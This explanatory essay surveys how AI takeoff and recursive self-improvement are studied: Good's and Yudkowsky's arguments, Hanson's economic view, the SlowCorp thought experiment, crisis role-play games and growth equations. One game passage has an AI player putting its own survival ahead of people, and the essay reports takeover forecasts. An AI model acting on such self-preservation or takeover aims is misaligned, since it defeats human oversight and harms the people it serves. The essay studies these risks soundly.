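# Studying recursive self-improvement and AI takeoff by simulation and sandboxed experiment

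## What takeoff is and how it can be studied without running it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems help with the next round. Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress once AI does much of the work of improving AI. It could be slow or fast, or it could start and then stall. According to the editor's introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), belief in a fast takeoff, or "FOOM", is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

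No one has observed a takeoff from beginning to end, and many people who think one is possible want to understand how it would go before it happens. They therefore study substitutes by reasoning about imagined cases, writing equations, running simulations, letting small AI agents rewrite their own code in closed computing environments, and measuring how well AI does individual AI research tasks. How much these methods can teach depends on the question being asked, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers several quite different questions.

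### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument comes from the mathematician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it. It has three steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
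2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought that if engineers could build a machine with average human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

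The argument depends most on its third step, which has the least support. Good's premises imply that a machine can design a better one, but not how much better it will be or how long the design will take. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the machines keep improving forever, but their total gain stays below a fixed limit. Hall (2007) made a related point in *Self-Improving AI*. If people can, given enough time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the people or the machine could keep improving without limit.

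Good's machine starts out above every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI and its dangers since the 1990s, described a "seed AI" that starts much lower. The term was in use by November 1999, when Yudkowsky (1999) answered a critic of the idea in *Re: AI*, a message in an online discussion. The *Seed AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong gives the popular version, a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention and so climbs from minimal intelligence to the human level or beyond.

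Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He expected such a system to be of little help with its own construction for a long time. At first it could only optimize code, as a compiler does when it translates a program into machine instructions. Then it might improve a handful of its components, judged by measures the programmers supply, without noticeably speeding up the project. Later it might take over a good part of the work while human creativity still drove nearly all the progress. He noted that even when an improvement to the AI lets it improve one of its parts again, that second gain need not make a third possible.

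Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, results accumulate but the improver stays the same. Human culture, for example, has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, while the brains doing the learning have stayed about the same. In the strong kind, the results make the improver itself more intelligent. He argued that the history of human culture therefore doesn't limit how slow strong self-improvement could be at first or how fast it could become later.

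### Four claims in one phrase

By 2015 there was enough writing on such systems for a survey, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, offered definitions, a catalogue of types and an analysis of the limits that computation itself sets. The vocabulary has not settled since. In September 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complained that some people use "RSI" for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost every technology there has ever been, while others reserve it for full automation. It helps to separate four claims:

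- AI helps with AI research.
- AI can do all of AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors call research "automatable" when AI makes technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might go on employing humans all the same.
- Progress accelerates by itself. In self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.
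- Capability explodes. Usage differs on this one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) meant a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues keep "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is something that happens in equations.

A blacksmith's shop shows how far apart the top and bottom of this list are. Suppose a smith uses a hammer to make a new hammer, which takes four hours of striking and six hours of waiting for the fire to heat the iron. If the new hammer strikes twice as fast, the next one takes eight hours to make instead of ten. If speed keeps doubling, the hammers after that take seven hours, six and a half, six and a quarter, and so on. Each hammer helps make a better one for as long as the shop stays open, but no hammer will ever take less than six hours.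 Replacing the smith with a robot doesn't help, because the robot has to wait for the fire too. Output would take off only if better hammers also led to fires that heat the iron faster.

Several inputs could be bottlenecks in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers themselves. They also stress that ideas may get harder to find, and for both reasons they reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Their models also allow for growth spurts, in which progress accelerates by itself for a while and then stalls. Progress could stall because little room for improvement is left. For example, if a piece of low-level code already runs at 50 percent of the efficiency that the hardware permits, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as efficient.

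The policy dispute involves the same distinction. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, Ball (2026) separates "weak" from "strong" recursion and complains that public debate treats them as one. He wants laws to forbid companies from handing control of AI development to AI. But he regards using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice, and worries that fear of runaway RSI will make it suspect. Even readers who disagree with him about how safe the practice is can accept that evidence for it is not yet evidence for an intelligence explosion.

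### Why the speed matters, and why waiting is a poor way to learn it

Much of the concern about takeoff is about time. Suppose that a thorough safety test of a new model takes two months. If a successor arrives every year, there is time to run the test and act on the results. If one arrives every month, the tested model is two generations old by the time the results are in. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from late 2026, Rodriguez says that each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next. Cunningham and colleagues extend the point to regulators, legal systems and labour markets, which adjust at their own pace.

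Faster progress also makes a lead matter more. Suppose one company is six months behind another at today's pace. If the leader speeds up tenfold before the follower does, six months amount to five years of progress at the old rate, and a modest commercial advantage starts to resemble the gap between a modern army and an old one. The economists' paper gives this as a reason to expect power imbalances between firms and between states.

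Watching a live takeoff and slowing down if it moves too fast has two weaknesses. The first is that evidence of it moving too fast arrives when it is already doing so. The second is that, even with plenty of time, a live takeoff would be hard to learn from, because it is a single uncontrolled run in which everything changes at once, and its owner holds the records.

An early sign of takeoff appeared in the autumn of 2026. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks with internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rodriguez reports that METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

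This is about as good as outside observation gets, and it settled little. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was about to sell shares to the public at the time. Ball relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster, while Rodriguez reports that METR had looked at computing power and ruled it out as the explanation. An outsider cannot decide between these two accounts. Even at face value, the finding shows that AI was helping a great deal with AI research, but not that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic was not holding its other inputs fixed.

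Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people revised their forecasts in response, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The same post has a section on the many sceptics. Well-informed people drew such different conclusions from one data set that there is a case for methods that vary one thing at a time.

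### From thought experiment to live system

Describing those methods requires four terms. The base model is the trained neural network inside an AI agent, a very large file of numbers that turns text into more text. The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the base model that let it run programs, keep notes, check its work and try again. Compute is the computing power used to train AI models, run them or experiment with them. A sandbox is a computing environment that its operators intend to isolate, so that an agent's actions inside it don't affect anything outside.

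Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites "its source code", as though the whole mind were a program text. In a present-day agent, only the scaffold is program text. An agent can edit its scaffold in minutes, and a researcher can read the edit. Changing the base model means training it, and training a new frontier model takes a great deal of compute. So an agent that "rewrites itself" may well end up with the same base model it started with.

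The methods differ in how much actually runs:

| Method | What runs | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | Nothing but human reasoning, alone or in a role-play | Assumptions in words | A possible course of events, or a hole in an argument |
| Equation | Nothing; paper is enough | Quantities and assumed relations between them | Conditions under which growth fades, holds steady or accelerates |
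| Simulation | An ordinary program that updates numbers step by step | Starting values and a rule for each step | Curves, dates and ranges |
| Sandboxed experiment | A real AI agent that improves itself, within limits | A base model, a first scaffold, a scoring test, a compute budget | A changed agent, and its score after each round |
| Test of one research step | A real AI system at work on one piece of AI research | A task, a time or compute limit, often human results to compare | A score, a cost or a speed-up |
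| Live system | An AI that improves itself or its successors in earnest, with no fixed limit | Whatever its owners give it | A takeoff, or none |

The order is approximate. A test of a single research step may use a far stronger model and far more compute than a sandboxed experiment, but it doesn't feed its results back into the system being tested, so there is no second round. A sandboxed experiment does feed its results back, usually on a small scale.

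Cunningham and colleagues, for example, combined their equation with the available data and calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on a common index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models was 9 percent, based on a survey that probably overstated the AI's benefit. They did this without having an AI improve anything. But neither a calculation like this nor a simulation can reveal that its assumptions about the world are wrong, because it only works out their consequences. In a sandbox, by contrast, an agent can do something that nobody wrote into the experiment.

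A simulation of self-improvement produces only numbers about imaginary AI systems. A successful sandboxed experiment performs a little self-improvement, leaving a working agent that is better at its task than the one that started. Someone could copy that agent out of the sandbox and use it. Some critics say that such an experiment is AI development, and that calling it an experiment only makes it sound safer.

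We can therefore ask whether each method teaches us about a real takeoff, or only about the assumptions, small agents and short tasks that went into it. We can also ask whether it avoids the risk of running a real takeoff, or takes a smaller amount of the same risk with someone watching.

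## Thought experiments and role-playing exercises

Good's argument left open how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and tried to answer it from the history of species, economies and computers. Others have since imagined AI companies with very unusual workforces, or role-played a takeoff in tabletop exercises. No AI improves itself in any of these exercises, so any lessons must come from what people already know.

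### Returns on reinvested thinking

Suppose an AI uses its intellectual work to improve itself, by getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. The improved AI can do more work, which it can use in the same way. Yudkowsky asks how much extra thinking each round produces. He labels this return k, a letter borrowed from reactor physics, and describes three cases.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts w units of work into itself might get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round returns 6.908 units, using natural logarithms. If the AI adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915. The next round also returns 6.915, so further reinvestment brings almost no improvement. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case,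 engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish so little more than one that nobody bothers to build that many.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". Progress compounds, like the world economy, and growth gradually speeds up as AI gets cheaper and takes over more of the work. If k is far above 1 and the gains arrive quickly, the result is an explosion. The AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories, and is much more intelligent by the time the easy improvements run out.

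Yudkowsky had no self-improving AI to examine, so he looked for evidence in other processes, including Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), the progress of chess programs and, above all, human evolution. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, and later *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus*. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one, perhaps ten times as long, but it didn't. Nor had natural selection itself become better at improving intelligence. If a process that never improves can keep making substantial gains, a process that improves with every gain ought to do better still. Yudkowsky calls this version "incredibly oversimplified", though he says his longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

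Paul Christiano doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI takeoff. In an earlier essay, which Yudkowsky went through in their written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless by human standards because evolution did not select for usefulness. A process can make smooth progress on what it optimizes while everything else changes abruptly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise more smoothly than it did between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes turned something like a chimpanzee into a species that builds nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes to a mind make it far more capable, and that AI researchers could stumble on one.

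The reply shows that such jumps are possible, but not how likely AI research is to hit one, or whether AI will have changed the world by slower means first. We know of only one species that made the jump, which is too few to settle the matter.

### Hanson's inference from economic history

The economist Robin Hanson starts from economic growth and reaches a different conclusion. As Yudkowsky reconstructs the argument (he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account), it goes like this:

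1. The world is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds. For many decades the result has been roughly exponential growth, which has neither collapsed nor exploded.
2. Nothing about switching from brains to silicon should change that pattern.
3. A single AI would be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so it would contribute only a tiny part of the progress in computer science.
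4. Growth will therefore speed up gradually and across the whole economy, and no single AI will race ahead by improving itself.

In 1998 Hanson forecast that a world economy with machine intelligence would take between a month and a year to double, compared with about 23 years for an economy that grows by 3 percent a year. Even at those speeds, many parties would share in the growth, and people would have some chance to react.

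The two men disagree at step 2. Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers all brought enormous gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking. The growth record therefore comes from a world in which the most important tool, the brain, never improved. An AI could improve its equivalent of the brain, so Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to rise sharply above the human one.

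A defender of Hanson could say that people have long invested in better thinking, through writing, schools, computers and larger research teams. On this view, the thinker is the whole economy, and its centuries of self-improvement have produced exponential growth. If only the brain counts, we have no record of self-improvement. More growth statistics won't help us choose between these views, because human brains stayed much the same throughout. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, precisely enough for known history to contradict it.

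### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask about something closer to home. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of the essay, with help from Eli Lifland, as a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Few people have a feel for what 200,000 superb researchers would achieve if they thought fifty times faster than humans. Many more have a feel for what happens to a research lab when it loses staff and time. So the essay begins with a badly handicapped company and then turns the comparison around, with these figures:

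| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company today | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

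All three companies have the same total compute. SlowCorp has to use it up in a week. AutomatedCorp's fifty years stand for a single calendar year in which AI researchers work at fifty times human speed.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The handicaps therefore slow SlowCorp by at least a factor of ten. AutomatedCorp has roughly the same advantages over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, so it should improve AI algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp does. His best guess is twenty times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to gain little, has to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, someone who expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

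The essay lists most of the possible explanations for the difference. People on large teams get in each other's way, so each of the 196,000 researchers that AutomatedCorp adds contributes less than each of the 3,200 that SlowCorp lacks would. Greenblatt allows for this by dividing the staff by 5 for SlowCorp and multiplying it by 50 for AutomatedCorp. On his assumptions about crowding, each change alters output by a factor of about three. People also lose much of a one-week project to getting started, which he concedes probably makes SlowCorp look worse than it should. And losing its few best people may hurt a lab more than raising everyone to their level would help it.

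The strongest objection concerns the balance between researchers and chips. A wheat farmer who loses 99 percent of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps, because land is then the limit. AI companies likewise have a mix of staff and chips that roughly suits them, and SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are both far from it. By the essay's figures, NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher, SlowCorp has 625,000, and AutomatedCorp has one, a fifth of which is used to run the AI researcher. With only four-fifths of a chip left, even a brilliant researcher might well spend most of the time waiting for results.

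Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. The compute behind AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the influential image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025, so he sees no narrow range in which the two inputs are in balance. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that the real limit is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, which hasn't grown in the same way. The reader asked whether anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on something as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Another replied that the field had years to adapt as compute grew, whereas a SlowCorp dropped into the present couldn't finish even one ordinary training run, because those take more than a week. This second reader thought the fair comparison was with a SlowCorp from a world that had always worked under such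 limits, but had no intuition about how fast AI would advance there.

Greenblatt also argues against treating our own position as special. He imagines aliens who have about as much compute as we do but whose researchers are fifty times slower and no better than our median. To them, NormalCorp would look like a fantastically automated company. They might doubt, as we do, that so much extra labour would be useful, and by Greenblatt's estimate they would be wrong. Unless we have a particular reason to think that extra labour stops helping right around the human level, we should guess that it would help AutomatedCorp too. This argument works well against a vague feeling that returns must run out near the human level, but less well against the wheat objection, because the aliens would also have built their methods around the researchers and chips they had, and a sudden change in the mix would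 disrupt them too.

The figure of twenty is therefore Greenblatt's guess, based on another of his guesses. He says he doesn't see how anyone could be confident about the returns to better labour without experiments that vary its quality. The thought experiment is still useful because a sceptic has to estimate how much slower SlowCorp would progress, or name the asymmetry and say how large it is. But it covers only the initial boost from automation. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find, although Greenblatt thinks that with a boost above twenty it would be hard to avoid at least three years' worth of AI progress in the first year.

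### Acting out a takeoff

Role-playing exercises add other people, who have their own aims and do things that a lone essayist might not think of. The AI Futures Project runs one based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI self-improvement leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its own successors. Dice rolls determined that the AI would put its own survival ahead of doing right by people if it had to choose between them. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did.

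The organisers set the speed of AI progress in advance to match their own forecast. Players can learn how it feels to govern during such a takeoff and where their plans fail, but not whether a takeoff would be that fast. The "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, an American research institute, have the same limitation. Players act as the president's senior security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis that the organisers have written.

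*Intelligence Rising* has a longer track record. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects three facilitators' impressions from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. A typical game had eight to twelve players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides where to direct its research effort, in secret if it likes, and all teams' choices take effect at once. The facilitator judges the outcomes, often with dice. Research advances through four levels towards AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

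Races between the companies were very common. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, somebody often cheated. Teams that were losing sometimes attacked the leader. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew the safety arguments well. This last result is the most interesting, since one might have expected such players to be more careful than real executives. But they were also trying to win a game, and they faced no real consequences for taking risks with humanity.

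Other results followed directly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would outrun governments unless the governments acted early, and they report that companies outran governments in most games. They also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider faster progress than they expected. Events later matched the faster pace better than the designers had anticipated, but the 43 games could not have shown that this pace was realistic, because it was built into them. Players, most of them from Europe and the United States, tended to portray China as careful about AI safety, which is evidence of how they picture China.

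The game's three facilitators helped design it, ran it, judged the moves and co-wrote the findings. They acknowledge in the paper that they pushed the stories in particular directions. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied on memory for much of the rest.

METR ran a more modest exercise that was more informative about speed. Kwa (2026) describes a two-hour game in which a manager and two researchers at METR played themselves, working on their real current projects, and pretended to have much stronger AI. Their colleague Thomas Kwa was the game master. The imaginary AI had a "time horizon" of 200 hours, meaning that it succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours. It succeeded 80 percent of the time at 40-hour tasks. The rest of the world still had the AI of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Every 15 minutes of play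 covered half a working day, and the players got through two days, recording what they and their agents did in a shared spreadsheet. When the quality of a piece of work was hard to check, Kwa decided how well the AI had done.

Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the AI available at the time. Kwa warns against relying on this estimate, because optimism may have inflated it and it would vary between teams. Using the low end, he calculates that if an AI with 17 times the horizon makes people three times as fast, speed grows as the horizon to the power 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon would then make the work only about 30 percent faster.

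How the players spent their time is more instructive than the estimate. Their agents carried out ideas almost as soon as anyone had them, so people spent the day reading results, checking work and trying to stay organised. By the second simulated day, one researcher was kept busy just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Kwa then sketched how a future METR paper might go. The agents would need about 8 hours for their part, not counting the time to run the tests, but the whole project would take 42 days. Faster agents would not shorten the ten days spent waiting for an AI company to grant access to an unreleased model, or the fourteen days for the company to review the findings, though some of the other work could go on in parallel.

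This is more convincing than a player's decisions as president in *Intelligence Rising*, because METR's staff know from experience how long a review takes. They don't know what a 200-hour AI would be like, and on that point the game could only reflect Kwa's assumptions. Their job is also to measure AI systems rather than improve them. Kwa lists a version about AI research itself among the variants he would like to run, to inform models of takeoff.

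Kwa thinks that waiting could take up most of a future project, and he expects people to adapt by running several projects at once and by starting long experiments before they know whether they need them. He and Tom Cunningham, one of the players, also think that agents could predict what a reviewer would say, or how a survey or an experiment would turn out. The researcher could then revise the work many times before asking for the real answer. How much time this saves depends on how good the predictions are, which the game could not test because its agents were imaginary.

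## Equations and toy programs for self-improvement

Yudkowsky wanted both sides of his dispute with Hanson to write down their assumed returns as a curve. Most people who have tried something like this start from the same short equation. If A is a measure of how good an AI system is, then

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k scales this speed and is unrelated to the k that Yudkowsky borrowed from reactor physics. The growth exponent p determines how much faster a better AI improves. When A doubles, the speed of improvement doubles if p is 1, more than doubles if p is above 1, and less than doubles if p is below 1.

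### Three kinds of growth

In this table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, so all three processes begin at the same speed. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 | 3,125 | infinite |

With p at 1, growth is exponential, and A multiplies by about 2.7 every year. With p at 0.8, A gains more each year than the year before, but its growth rate (the speed of improvement as a percentage of A) falls from 100 percent a year at the start to 56 percent after four years. With p at 1.2, the growth rate climbs to 500 percent a year by the end of year four, and A grows beyond every finite number at the end of year five, a point mathematicians call a singularity. After one year, the three values of A are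 still close enough that a rough measurement might not distinguish them.

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. He explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that people who use such models usually claim only that the curve might fit well for a while, and that something will stop the real process before the singularity. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that it must stop because even a large number of researchers would have to solve some problems one after another, and because hardware can only run so fast. They add that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth at issue here.

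An exponent p above 1 doesn't mean that anything dramatic will happen soon, because the timing also depends on k. Starting from A = 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. If k is 0.1 instead of 1, the process with p = 1.2 takes fifty years to reach it. After four years its A is only about 1.5, while the process with p = 0.8 and k = 1 has reached 19.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

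To work out what p might be, modellers have turned to the economics of research. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to theories that predicted faster growth from a larger research effort, because the record of the industrialised countries didn't fit them. AI modellers now use a version of the equation that Jones proposed instead:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two letters stand for effects that slow progress.

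The first, λ (lambda), accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 if λ is 0.7, because some researchers repeat others' work.

The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology has become four times as good, the same researchers improve it by only half the percentage per year that they used to. For example, Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip, the doubling described by Moore's law, came to require 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s.

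If the number of human researchers is fixed, p is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate falls. In Jones's theory, technology can keep growing exponentially only because the number of researchers keeps growing.

Now let AI do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently it runs. An AI that is twice as efficient needs half the computing power for the same work, so a fixed amount of compute, C, can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then L = C × A. Put that into Jones's equation, and it becomes

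dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the equation we started with, where p = 1 + λ − β. Automation adds λ to the exponent because each gain in efficiency now also enlarges the workforce.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, a fixed team of humans has p = 0.5 and a workforce of AI researchers has p = 1.2. Swapping the two values gives the AI workforce p = 0.8, and making them equal gives it p = 1. Fairly small differences between the two drags could therefore produce all three rows of the table.

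The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, one doubling of effort makes AI about 2.6 times as efficient. The automated workforce is then 2.6 times as large, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows only about 1.6-fold and the next doubling of effort takes longer.

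Chan and colleagues use this condition, as does Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the corresponding quantity "returns to software R&D" and also uses 1 as the threshold.

Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, which is p here. The exponent and the ratio λ/β both have their threshold at 1, so a reader can mix them up without noticing. But a ratio of 2 might come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which gives an exponent of only 1.5. If A and k both start at 1, an exponent of 1.5 leads to a singularity after two years, and an exponent of 2 leads to one after one year.

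Even a correct value of r doesn't determine how soon the singularity comes, because p = 1 + β(r − 1) also depends on β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, r is 1.2 and the singularity comes after about seven years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is also 1.2, but the singularity takes twenty years.

The derivation also leaves out experiments, which need computing power of their own. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the condition for an explosion depends on how easily research labour can replace that computing power:

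- If labour replaces it easily, the condition is still that λ exceeds β.
- In an intermediate case, only part of λ counts. If labour and compute carry equal weight, the λ of 0.7 in the example contributes 0.35, so p falls from 1.2 to 0.85 and the explosion disappears.
- If labour is a poor replacement, additional AI researchers eventually achieve almost nothing. An explosion would then require β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed team of humans could set off an explosion under that condition, and the paper dismisses it as fairly implausible.

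The same values of λ and β can imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on an assumption about experiments that isn't in Jones's equation.

### Resistance that rises with intelligence

Jones's β is closely related to "recalcitrance", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system's resistance to improvement. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that intelligence rises at a speed equal to "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance.

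Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the growth rate of intelligence as effort divided by resistance. Some of the effort comes from the system itself and is proportional to its intelligence, while outsiders such as human programmers contribute a constant amount. If resistance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which Benthall counts as an intelligence explosion. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out in the long run, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If the growth rate is taken as proportional to intelligence raised to the power p, then p is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

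In a small example, intelligence starts at 1 and effort always equals intelligence plus 1. If resistance stays at 2, intelligence reaches about 14 after four years and 296 after ten. If resistance starts at 2 but always equals effort, intelligence grows by exactly 1 a year, reaching 5 after four years and 11 after ten.

Benthall says that the speed of improvement rises towards its long-run value, but whether it does depends on the constants. If outsiders contribute a great deal at the start and resistance is low, the speed starts above that value and falls towards it. Growth becomes linear in both cases.

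The more serious problem is that the argument doesn't establish how fast resistance rises. Benthall expects it to rise because a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for the rest. This is sensible, but it is equally consistent with resistance that rises as the square root of intelligence. In that case p would be 0.5, and intelligence would grow much faster than Benthall's straight line, though still slower than an exponential.

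Benthall tries to work out the resistance to improvement for one important ability, prediction. A system that predicts by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them because they are, by definition, what it believes before it has any evidence. And it could use better data, but it has to get that data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't go far by rewriting its own algorithms.

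This shows that there are limits, but not that they are close. A program that runs a million times slower than its hardware permits has plenty of room for explosive improvement. A system that can buy chips and run experiments also isn't confined to improving its own algorithms. Benthall allows for this and describes the argument as not decisive.

### When a curve reaches infinity

Both Jones's equation and Benthall's variant commit us to a particular formula. Ord asks what happens with any formula at all, writing dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. There is a simple test for whether A reaches infinity in finite time. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), since time is distance divided by speed. Add up these times from the starting point all the way to infinity:

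total time = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, there is a singularity at that time. If the total is infinite, A never gets there.

For f(A) = A^1.2 and a start at A = 1, the total is 5, which is the year in the table. For f(A) = A, the time to reach a level A is ln A, which grows without limit as A increases, so exponential growth has no singularity.

The equation dA/dt = A log A lies between them. Its growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But this curve has no singularity either, because the time needed to reach a given A involves log(log A), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is an exponential inside an exponential, A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value.

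Ord describes how such growth might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn from each other's work. The group then improves at a rate proportional to A log A.

Growth without a singularity isn't necessarily slower. If both processes start at A = 2 with k = 1, then after four years the A^1.2 process has reached about 570,000 and the A log A process about 27 quadrillion. (At A = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the second process would never begin.) The first process reaches infinity about four months later, but the second is larger for most of the time before that. Whether there is a singularity depends on how the curve behaves as A grows without limit, and no real AI will follow the curve that far.

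### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. They train a model, the model helps develop a successor, and the successor can't help until it works. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

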